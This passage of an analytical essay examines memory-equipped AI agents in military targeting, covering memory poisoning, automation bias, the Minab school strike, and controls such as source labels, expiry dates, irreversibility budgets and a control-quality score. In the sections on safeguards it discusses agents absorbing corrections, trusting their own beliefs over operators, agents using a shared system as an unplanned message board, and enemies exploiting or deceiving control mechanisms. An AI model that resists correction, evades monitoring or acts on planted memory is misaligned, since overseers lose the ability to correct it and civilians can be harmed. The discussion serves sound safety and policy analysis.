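Enemies deceived human analysts long before AI agents existed. In 1973 Egypt repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal for exercises, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up before the October attack for another exercise. An agent might recover from a deception faster than a human staff would, because its memory store keeps a record that someone can search and correct, while an analyst can't delete a false belief on request or list every judgement that rests on it.

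This reply is strongest when the memory is text, each entry records its source, and someone has discovered which report was false. In Motwani's enforced system, withdrawing a source removes everything it influenced. The division could withdraw the inspection report, rebuild the summary from the engineers' surveys, and have its agents reconsider the recommendation within minutes, which is faster than briefing every officer who had heard about the bridge.

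But Motwani found that withdrawing a source works only if the agent's notes preserve the link to it. If the summary on day 10 doesn't name the report, deleting the report leaves the false limit in place. Automatic text checks may not help either. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), a filter for toxic language passed at least 99% of memory summaries as clean, including those from toxic conversations, but agents that read the summaries from toxic conversations gave far more toxic replies than agents that read neutral ones. If developers have trained the model on the agent's past work, some of the falsehood may also be in the weights, where nobody can search for it.

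People also start an audit only when they have a reason to doubt an entry. Nobody investigates a bridge's weight limit when three entries support it, and by the time tanks cross the bridge and reveal the error, the anti-tank company has already moved away. In a human staff, one sceptical engineer might remember that nobody had surveyed the bridge. Agents that share a memory store and a model are likely to repeat the same mistake, although a human staff that relies on one briefing can too.

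A correction also has to reach every copy of the false entry, including any on an undersea vehicle that is out of contact.

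## Can a commander still exercise judgement over such an agent?

At a headquarters, an officer is present, communications links work, and US commanders say that nothing is struck without human approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the 2026 war with Iran that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). Davidovic argues that with some agents this approval is mostly for show, because the agent has already made the choices that matter.

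### The argument in steps

Davidovic's argument covers only some agents. They run on language models, and they combine sensor data, analyse intelligence or manage a battle where lives are at stake. It has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A use of lethal force is justified only if human judgement is a key part of the explanation for what happened.
2. The work of combining and interpreting data largely determines why a force strikes one target and not another.
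3. When an agent does this work, its initiative, interpretation, goal-seeking and memory move the decisive choices from people to the agent.
4. So the judgement of the people who approve the results no longer explains them.
5. So armed forces can't justifiably use such agents for this work, either now or in the foreseeable future.

The first premise comes from international discussions about military AI, whose participants agree that people must be involved but disagree about where. Davidovic uses "explanation" to mean the factors people would mention first if asked why things turned out as they did.

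Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Initiative means the agent decides when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person. Engineers can write a rule for this, such as "ask if the identification is doubtful", but the language model still interprets what counts as doubtful. Interpretation means making sense of conflicting reports. In one of Davidovic's examples, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted message asks for fuel for six trucks. The agent might decide that the mismatch is significant, perhaps because two trucks are hidden.

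Goal-seeking means that the agent turns a broad order into smaller goals. If a commander tells it to maintain air superiority over a sector, it might divide the job into conducting surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then reorder these tasks when a new radar track appears. The agent's memory affects these choices by changing how it interprets both the order and the evidence.

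Davidovic thinks human control can still reduce the risks of simpler tools, such as image recognition on a drone that explodes on its target.

### Knowledge or mistake?

A targeting officer might see two farm buildings on a screen, each with three trucks outside. The agent recommends striking only the northern one. The officer cannot tell from the screen whether the agent has a correct note from nine days ago that men unloaded rockets there, or whether it copied a grid reference wrongly and the note is really about a different farm.

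In Davidovic's account, memory adds to the problem because an agent that has it can respond differently to situations that look identical to an observer. The observer then can't tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake. An agent without memory can also make strange recommendations, but the officer can at least look at the same reports it used.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of an agent's 1,000 strike recommendations look odd. Of these, 50 are correct, based on information the officer doesn't have, and 20 are wrong. An officer who can't tell them apart will make 20 mistakes by approving all 70 and 50 by rejecting them all. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the officer should approve them all. If a wrongful strike does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a missed target, the officer should reject them all. In either case, the officer applies one rule to all 70, so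 examining the individual targets adds nothing.

Judgement becomes useful again if the officer can see something that separates the good recommendations from the bad. Suppose that reading the agent's notes lets the officer catch 16 of the 20 bad recommendations, but also leads them to reject five of the 50 good ones. The total falls to nine mistakes, with four bad recommendations accepted and five good ones rejected. An agent that keeps dated notes with their sources therefore leaves more room for judgement than one whose learning is stored in its weights. But reading takes time, and if an enemy planted the report behind a note, the note will make a bad recommendation look sound.

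### Where else human judgement might come in

A critic could say that people exercise their judgement before deployment, when engineers design the agent, testers examine it and officials approve it. Several international proposals already count such decisions as a form of human control. Davidovic agrees that people needn't decide every step, but replies that an agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans based on memory can end up far from anything its developers or commander had in mind, so that their intentions no longer explain the result.

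Her argument is supported by the difficulty of testing an agent whose notes keep changing, since the agent in use differs from the one that officials approved. But the distance between a commander's decision and its results also depends on the job. If a commander lets an agent recommend only one type of radar as a target, and only inside a marked area, that decision explains much of what follows, whatever the agent remembers.

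Davidovic calls it a serious objection that people could also supervise the agent while it works. In her view, nobody could follow so much processing in real time, so another AI system would have to monitor the agent and interpret its activity. The people in charge would then be judging whether the agents were working properly rather than whether a building is a lawful target. She leaves open whether that would be enough.

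This reply leaves out checks that people can do without following every step. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 targets and 1% of them are wrong. A team that rebuilds the case for 50 targets from the original images and reports has about a 40% chance of finding at least one error. If it rebuilds 300, the chance is 97%. Finding one would be a good reason to stop and check the rest. But if the strikes go ahead in the meantime, the checks don't protect people at the unsampled targets.

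Davidovic disputes the remaining defence, that a person makes the final decision, by comparing a commander who sees only the data an agent selected to a prosecutor misled by a police officer. The officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the murder weapon, but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. Although she signed the papers, the officer's omission explains the mistake.

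The story shows that a final decision can be worth little if someone earlier in the process withholds the crucial fact, but not that final decisions are always worth little. Prosecutors depend on police files every day, and a good one asks what is missing, sends an investigator back, or drops a weak case. Their judgement is worth more when they have the time, access and experience to do this.

### Commanders already rely on their staffs

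Commanders can't read every intercept, so they rely on summaries from intelligence officers. Those officers rely in turn on summaries from analysts, which leave out most of what the analysts saw, and no one can fully inspect the analysts' reasoning. If commanders can still exercise judgement while relying on these people, an agent isn't unacceptable merely because the commander can't fully inspect its reasoning.

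Davidovic could answer that the analyst is human. A staff's mistake leads back to a person who chose what to include and who can be questioned, retrained or punished, while the same mistake by an agent may lead back to nobody in particular. This reply works well if the purpose of human judgement is to make someone responsible, but less well if the purpose is safety, because a responsible person can still be wrong more often than a machine. Davidovic lists both purposes, along with human dignity and stable institutions, and her argument is not equally strong for each.

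Her standard for an explanation also shifts. In some places, human judgement only has to be part of the explanation, and a commander who might well have refused a strike would meet that standard. Elsewhere, it has to be among the main drivers of the outcome, a test that many commanders who trusted a human staff would also fail.

Human staff are easier for a commander to judge than agents in some ways and harder in others. A commander who has worked with an intelligence officer for a year knows when that officer tends to be overconfident. Different analysts also make different mistakes, while one agent may supply every headquarters in a theatre with the same ones. But a technician can search an agent's log or rerun its decision with one report removed, which nobody can do with an analyst.

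Such checks need people who still know how to do the work. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that repeatedly deferring to AI recommendations may erode operators' ability to make complex assessments themselves. Today's senior officers learned to judge intelligence by producing it, but their successors may have spent most of their careers approving intelligence that AI produced.

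### People who supervise machines

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice too much. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch a set of gauges in a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had none. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

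More recent work suggests that the effect depends on how much the user knows about AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently, and neither experiment involved an agent with memory.

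During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a battery of the US Patriot air-defence missile system shot down a British Tornado jet on 23 March, killing both crew members. According to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16 two days later, and in the following week a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Pentagon investigators named the system's automated functions as a contributing factor in all three cases.

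A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the defense secretary, examined Patriot's performance. The task force found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software", as quoted in MIT Technology Review. The design made sense for heavy missile attacks, when people would be too slow. But during 30 days of major combat, Iraq launched only nine tactical ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for every missile.

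When friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very accurate system makes mistakes that matter. Three misidentifications in 41,000 flights is an error rate of less than 0.01%, although the rate among aircraft that came near a battery must have been higher. But the system also misidentified one friendly aircraft for every three enemy missiles. An operator who approved every recommendation would have been right most of the time but would still have killed allies.

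People had knowledge that could have helped. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, pointed out that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British because the coalition controlled the skies. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quotes him calling for much more restrictive rules of engagement if the system couldn't tell a plane from a missile. But the crews lacked other information they might have used to overrule the software. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking those aircraft.

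CNAS, a Washington research organisation, attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. According to *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, the Army Research Laboratory recommended redesigning the automation to give operators effective control and reconsidering how much expertise crews need. Both recommendations assume that human supervision can work, but only if crews have enough skill and information to disagree with the machine.

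A Patriot crew had far less time than most headquarters staff do, and the system had no language model or agent memory. An officer reviewing an agent's list of targets may have hours, which makes catching an error more likely, unless the list grows so long that the officer has only minutes for each target.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to military fact sheets cited by Defense One (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), the total had passed 13,000 by day 38, which averages about one every four minutes over the whole period.

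These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked in parallel. The number of teams needed is

teams = targets per hour × hours per target

If each review takes half an hour, 21 teams working around the clock could review 1,000 targets a day. At two hours per review, it would take 83 teams. A large military could provide either number, so the pace alone doesn't prove that reviews were rushed.

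General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the operation followed months and in some cases years of work on these targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. People could therefore have examined many of the first thousand targets without time pressure, but such a list risks going out of date.

Time pressure probably matters more later in a war, when a force has used up its list of prepared targets. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the targets in Iran were mostly exhausted. New targets have to come from recent data, which leaves less time to review them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, considers the time operators have to review each target "exceedingly small" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). This is an expert's opinion, and he doesn't give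 a measured time.

Feldstein also says that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Targeting software can help a commander decide what to hit next, but it doesn't assess whether hitting more targets will win the war. A commander could carefully approve every strike without exercising judgement on that question.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor says it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved. A UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

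The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. KEYT reported that investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, and that an official explained the delay by saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The public's information therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials and press accounts, which partly conflict.

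The accounts agree most about the outdated intelligence. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military had not updated its record to match. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public sources, including business listings, showed a school there. The compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command had built up over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike, but without older images to compare, they had little reason to doubt the record.

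The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noted that the site was a school, but that the people choosing the targets missed the note.

The role of AI is less clear. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and said AI would have been unlikely to make the error. By September, reports on the unreleased review had a different emphasis. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing factors. Bloomberg reported that this system, Maven, had recommended the site. Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

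These accounts are mostly compatible. If people leave a false entry about a site in a database, software that ranks targets from that database may recommend the site, and reviewers who trust the software may approve it. The recommendation would be wrong even if the software worked as designed. Lawfare argues that the problem is how the Pentagon conducts its targeting, not whether AI was involved, and points to earlier mistakes such as the 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians.

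Nobody has shown that an agent's memory played any part in the strike. The known failure was in an ordinary record that people were supposed to update. If the false entry had been there for years, the pace of the first day can't be the main cause, although less hurried reviewers might have found the school.

The strike supports Davidovic's second premise, because the data explains the result better than the final approval does. But it also suggests the problem is older than language-model agents, since a human staff with a stale database can leave the person who approves a strike with just as little real choice. An agent that kept its own notes might have carried the same false label forward. It might also have connected the analyst's warning to the target, which is the kind of link advocates want memory to make possible.

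### Could these tools improve judgement?

One argument for these tools is that people make serious mistakes without them. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. A tool that had checked the Minab site against public maps and flagged any mismatch for a person to check might have prevented the strike by giving the human reviewers a reason to doubt the target, which they lacked. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for such a tool.

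Faster information can also protect people. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. Such a warning is useful because the pilot can act on it at once, and an unnecessary evasive turn usually does far less harm than a mistaken strike.

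CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a broader case, based on case studies of how AI tools could help with resupplying ammunition and planning daily air missions, which now follows a 72-hour cycle. It concludes that both could become faster and need fewer people while "maintaining quality and human judgement". The studies describe what suitable tools could do, so they don't test whether officers would judge better. CSET also found that the main obstacle is getting data out of slides and spreadsheets kept by individual units. Combining that data would also help a human staff.

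The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, falling below 30% in bad conditions, while human analysts reached 84%. Those figures are old and concern image recognition, so they are weak evidence of how accurate a current language model is when it combines many sources.

In a newer, more worrying test, Claude Opus 5.5 classed a primary school in Iran as a legitimate target about 70% of the time, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The evaluation company Vals AI ran the test as a set of simulations, which can't show what happened in Minab, but the result is evidence against the claim that AI would be unlikely to make such an error.

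Better accuracy might not reduce the total harm either. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which crash less often than human drivers, but adds that automation also makes more strikes possible. If N is the number of strikes and e is the share that wrongly hit civilians, the number of such strikes is

wrongful strikes = N × e

A tool that halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes raises the total number of errors by half. Commanders decide whether to use the time they save to check targets or to strike more of them, and that decision may matter more than the tool's accuracy.

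Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that copies existing procedures can make that kind of error faster. He thinks the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards, which matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, he says, so companies don't build them.

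Lewis's point about checking matters for an agent with memory because, if nobody checks what a strike hit, the agent may store the strike as a success and treat the next similar site as a better target.

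## Which safeguards and rules could keep such agents under control?

The software around an agent could keep it from learning the wrong lesson from a strike whose result nobody has checked. It could wait to record a success until someone inspects the site, label the entry as unconfirmed, or delete it after a month. But every such control takes away some of what the military wanted from an agent with memory. Limits on long missions also have drawbacks, and an enemy can exploit some of them.

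### Controls on memory

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes tagging each of a military agent's beliefs with the sensor feeds, reports and reasoning steps that support it, so that the software can set aside and rebuild whatever came from a compromised source. One drawback is that the tags can reveal secret sources. If a tag shows that a bridge's weight limit came from an intercepted phone call, every logistics officer who reads it learns that someone is listening to that phone. The unit could replace the source's name with a code number, but an officer would then have to ask someone with the key how far to trust the information.

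Engineers can also limit what an agent may write to its memory. For example, they could let it store facts but keep its orders in a separate file that only the commander can change. The brigade's supply agent could then note that the armoured battalion had asked for more fuel, but it couldn't turn those requests into a standing rule to send more. It might still drift toward sending more, because a long list of requests can influence a model even without such a rule.

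A tighter version gives the agent a form with fixed fields, such as sensor, fault and date. The form makes it harder to plant instructions, but also harder to record anything its designers didn't foresee. A radar that produces false tracks in heavy rain fits the form, while a neighbouring unit whose reports run two hours late may not. The limit also has to cover every place the agent can leave text. In the incident OpenAI disclosed in July, agents used a shared system as a message board, which nobody had planned.

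An expiry date limits how long a false entry can do harm, even if nobody ever discovers it. But true entries expire as well, so someone has to confirm the ones worth keeping. If N entries are worth keeping and each lasts D days, then

confirmations per day = N / D

If 3,000 entries each expire after 30 days, the staff must confirm 100 a day, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. If they expire after 90 days, the work takes less than three hours a day, but a false entry can last three times as long. It would be better to set each expiry date according to the kind of fact. A ship's position is out of date within hours, while a bridge's weight limit can hold for years unless someone damages the bridge.

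Expiry dates fail if the agent copies an old fact into a new summary with a later expiry date. To prevent this, the software could give each summary the earliest expiry date among its sources. Confirming an entry must also involve new evidence. In Minab, where reviewers had no older images to compare, an expiry date might have led only to another review of the same kind.

Once officers know a memory is wrong, they can reset part or all of it. In Sahoo's partial reset, the operator names the contested beliefs, the software returns the agent's confidence in them to a neutral value, and the agent rebuilds them from sources the operator has approved. A full reset returns the whole memory to a verified baseline.

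A unit that keeps daily copies could instead restore an earlier one. If the enemy plants a false report on day 3 and an officer discovers it on day 30, the copy from day 2 is clean, but restoring it loses four weeks of notes. The unit could recover much of what was lost by giving the agent the reports from those weeks again, without the false one. It would need to have kept those reports, and the staff would have to manage without an up-to-date agent in the meantime.

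### Limits on time, place and authority

The simplest limits on a long mission are an end date and a geographic boundary. If separate software enforces the date, a vehicle that must stop tracking ships on day 40 will stop, whatever its notes contain. A boundary is harder to enforce because the vehicle has to know where it is. If a vehicle without GPS misjudges its position by 0.1% of the distance travelled (an invented figure), it could be a nautical mile off after 1,000 nautical miles, so the boundary needs at least that much margin. These limits cap the harm an agent can do, but they don't make it behave any better before the end date or inside the boundary. They can also hamper the mission, since a vehicle that reaches its end date while following an enemy submarine has to let the submarine go.

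Commanders can also grant authority that lapses unless they renew it. In the earlier example, a vehicle that made contact every ten days kept following submarines for six days after a ceasefire. If its order had lapsed after five days, the vehicle would have violated the ceasefire for only one day. But if the war had continued, it would have done nothing useful for five of every ten days.

Longer authority wastes less time because it is less likely to lapse by accident. Suppose the vehicle tries to make contact every ten days during an 80-day mission, which gives it seven chances to renew its authority, and each attempt has a 10% chance of failing. If authority lasts ten days, there is a 52% chance that it lapses by accident at least once. If it lasts 20 days, it lapses only after two failures in a row, and the chance falls to about 5%, but a cancelled order could stay in force for almost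 20 days. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and an enemy jamming the link can cause several in a row.

Each permission can have its own time limit. Permission to attack might lapse after a day and permission to follow ships after ten, while permission to navigate and avoid collisions lasts for the whole mission. The vehicle could then still get home safely after its other permissions expired.

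Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a commander has no real authority over an action that a system completes before anyone can intervene. Oktenli proposes that the system pause for a fixed time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation doesn't arrive. The check would run outside the model, ideally in hardware that the AI system doesn't control, because an enemy who can shape what a model reads may make it treat a forbidden action as allowed. In a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, the attackers misled a model by presenting the operation as an authorised defensive exercise.

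Making an agent stop when it lacks authorisation works only if doing nothing is safe. If an air-defence battery aborts, the incoming missile may hit its target. If a supply agent stops after taking fuel from one hospital but before delivering it to another, both may run short. Designers therefore have to choose a safe default for each stage of a job.

A short pause may also achieve little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exception for time-critical defences. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but not to examine the evidence. At five seconds each, an officer would take 83 minutes to decide on all 1,000 targets that US forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran.

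Pauses before irreversible acts also miss harm that builds up through small steps. To catch it, Sahoo proposes an irreversibility budget. Each tool call gets a score, from 0 for a read-only database query to 1 for sending a weapons release authorisation. The software adds up the scores, and the agent must ask for new authorisation when the total reaches a limit set by the commander. The scores are hard to set because the same action can be harmless or disastrous. Moving a screening unit is easy to undo on a quiet day, but may not be an hour before an attack.

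Oktenli would also give a system less freedom where the target matters more. It could collect extra sensor data or change position by itself, but a person would have to approve a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. The system would also hand the decision to a person when its inputs became less trustworthy or its proposed action didn't match its own assessment. This puts human attention where a mistake would be worst, but it depends on knowing what the target is. In Minab, the outdated record didn't show that part of the site had become a school, so a rule requiring extra approval near schools might never have applied. Such a rule would work better with a list of protected sites from a separate source that the agent couldn't edit.

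### When the link fails

Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest operational reason for autonomy. It also considers mistakes most dangerous in that situation, because nobody can recall the machine. The safeguards differ in how well they work without a communications link and in what an enemy could do with them.

| Safeguard | Without contact | How an enemy could exploit it |
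|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Still work | Forge the label of a trusted source |
| Limits on writing | Still work | Word a falsehood so that it fits the form |
| Expiry dates | Still work | Wait until a warning expires |
| Reset by an operator | Unavailable | Make a good source look compromised |
| Time limit | Still works | Delay the agent until its time runs out |
| Boundary | Works if the agent knows its position | Send false navigation signals |
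| Authority that lapses | Lapses | Jam the renewal |
| Human approval for a strike | The agent must abort | Jam the request |

Any rule that stops an agent when it loses contact gives the enemy a way to switch it off. Sahoo calls deliberate attacks on an agent's controls "denial-of-governance". For example, an enemy might fake evidence that a reliable sensor was compromised, so that operators wipe everything the agent learned from it. The enemy could also make a working drone appear to misbehave, so that the rest of the group excludes it.

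Sahoo suggests countering such attacks by keeping the exact thresholds secret, varying them at random within approved ranges, and including the attacks in tests before deployment. Random variation makes it harder for an enemy to find the trigger, but also for the commander to predict when the agent will stop.

Whether a false stop is acceptable depends on the agent's job. For an agent that attacks targets, a false stop usually just delays a strike, while a wrongful strike can't be undone. For one that defends a ship against missiles, a false stop may be the worse mistake. How an agent stops also matters. Sahoo's examples of a safe state are returning to base, holding position and powering down. An undersea vehicle that powers down might drift into enemy hands, and one that returns to base might show a pursuer where the base is.

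### A score for human control

Sahoo combines many of these controls in a framework for military agents. It covers six ways people can lose control of an agent, with a measure for each.

| Failure | What happens | Measure (1 is best, 0 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the operator | Agreement between intended and actual meaning |
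| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but replans so that little changes | Actual change in behaviour as a share of the intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement | 1 minus the largest gap in confidence between agent and operator |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small authorised steps add up to something nobody can undo | Share of the irreversibility budget left |
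| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | 1 minus the time since the last check-in, as a share of a set maximum |
| Cascade severance | Agents react defensively to a compromised partner, and control over the group breaks down | Share of the group that responds and follows orders |

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

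Above 0.8, the mission continues as normal. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the operators check the agent more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it may only protect itself and hold its position, and a person must authorise each action. Below 0.2, it goes into its safe state. Software outside the agent enforces the restrictions, so the agent can't avoid them by arguing.

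The operators get some of the measurements by occasionally sending a control probe, a small, harmless correction such as turning a secondary sensor slightly. The agent must not be able to tell probes from ordinary commands, or it could obey only the probes.

In Sahoo's worked example, eight drones watch a contested river crossing. The score, which equals the lowest measure, starts at 0.92. At minute 23, the enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three drones become confident that a valuable target is nearby. The measure of agreement in beliefs falls to 0.64, a gap of 36 percentage points. For instance, a drone might be 86% sure of the target while the commander puts the chance at 50%. The score drops to 0.64, and the commander starts checking more often.

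At minute 28, the commander orders the drones to ignore the target. Two of the three comply, but the third makes only 40% of the intended change. The gap in beliefs has grown to 42 points, so the score falls to 0.58, which limits all the drones to reversible actions. At minute 33, the commander orders a partial reset of the third drone, and the software flags the false data for the whole group. The score rises to 0.71, then to 0.86 by minute 45.

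The framework's main advantage is that a commander can respond in stages instead of choosing between full autonomy and shutdown. But the example shows two problems with the score. Only the lowest measure counts, so with the same gap in beliefs, the score at minute 28 would still have been 0.58 if every drone had obeyed. Sahoo also scales the correction measure inconsistently. On the scale used at the start of the mission, the disobedient drone's result would be 0.40 instead of 0.67, which would lower the score to 0.40, on the edge of the next level of restriction.

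The irreversibility budget causes problems on long missions. By minute 33, it has fallen to 0.71. Because spending is cumulative, the score can't reach 0.86 unless someone refills or enlarges the budget. Allowing the agent more irreversible actions would therefore raise the measured quality of control. An agent that spends its budget normally would also lose the power to take irreversible actions after using just over 40% of it, because the score would drop below 0.6.

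The belief measure shows how much the agent and the commander disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose an agent connects an old analyst's note to a target and is 90% sure that the building is a school, while the commander thinks the chance is 10%. The measure falls to 0.2. Sahoo wants the agent to flag such a conflict and present its evidence, but to defer if the commander explicitly overrides it, unless deferring would break a built-in safety constraint.

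Lost contact alone can reduce the score to zero. If an undersea vehicle reaches its operators every ten days, and the maximum time between check-ins is also ten days, its score drops below 0.8 after two days, below 0.6 after four and below 0.2 after eight. To keep the score above 0.6 until the next contact, the maximum would have to be more than 25 days. But a vehicle with that maximum that lost contact for good could take irreversible actions for more than ten days and wouldn't enter its safe state until after day 20. The onboard software also couldn't update the measures that need an operator's current opinion or a new correction. The score therefore suits a group of drones that checks in every 15 minutes much better than a vehicle that is out of contact for weeks.

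Sahoo reports no test of the score on a real system, and the river crossing is an invented scenario. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against evidence and that the monitoring could overload operators.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The international lawyer Aurel Sari still cites its 25 January 2023 version in a working paper on target selection (Sari, 2026). That version requires new tests, and sometimes new approval, when a weapon changes, but the notes an agent keeps can change its behaviour without anyone noticing.

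The directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, but it sets no maximum number of hours or days. If the weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A weapon without a communications link can't get that input, so it must end the engagement. The limit applies to engagements rather than whole missions, so a vehicle could patrol for 80 days and still comply, as long as each attack stayed within the intended time and area.

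Oktenli criticises US policy for requiring human judgement without providing a mechanism to ensure that anyone exercises it before the system acts. According to Oktenli, Congress has ordered some supporting work through the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which directs the department to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and to set up senior governance for advanced AI.

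The directive is also department policy rather than a statute, so the board that Defense Secretary Hegseth created to waive non-statutory requirements could presumably waive parts of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to put minimum requirements into law soon, because changing a system becomes harder once forces depend on it.

### The UN text

Countries negotiate rules on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. In a 2023 report, the treaty's expert group recommended limiting the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

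A later and more detailed draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), says that states should limit the types of targets, duration, geographical area and number of engagements for a weapon operating autonomously. They should also be able to deactivate it in time, or build in a way for it to disable or destroy itself. The draft gives no figures for these limits, so a state could let a weapon operate for an hour or a year if those responsible could still adequately anticipate and control its effects. That condition becomes harder to meet as an agent's memory grows.

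Under the same draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds, selects or engages targets. They should also ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

It is unclear whether either provision covers an agent's notes. Suppose a commander authorises a vehicle to attack minelayers in a strait for five days, and the vehicle's notes gradually lead it to treat any slow vessel that stops at night as a minelayer. A state could argue that the mission parameters haven't changed, because the target type, area and duration are the same, but the vehicle is now attacking different ships. A reviewer concerned with the rule's purpose would presumably treat this as a significant change, because the notes affect how the weapon selects targets.

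An August paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) describes requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the group's July 2026 draft. For an agent with memory, traceability would presumably require something like source labels. Delegations kept changing the text until the end. On 3 September, the group's chair removed a disputed paragraph and used the word "material" throughout, because terms such as "substantially" were too ambiguous, according to an unofficial transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

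The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Earlier that day, according to another unofficial United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the text creates no new legal obligations and that paragraph 36D allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. On that reading, a long mission is acceptable if someone authorised its parameters at the start.

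Governments reacted differently to the result. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it doesn't fully reflect the progress made in the talks.

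The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

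The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, described the outcome more positively, as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Even so, the convention has no binding rule on how long an autonomous weapon may operate or when a state must retest it.

### Agents that only advise

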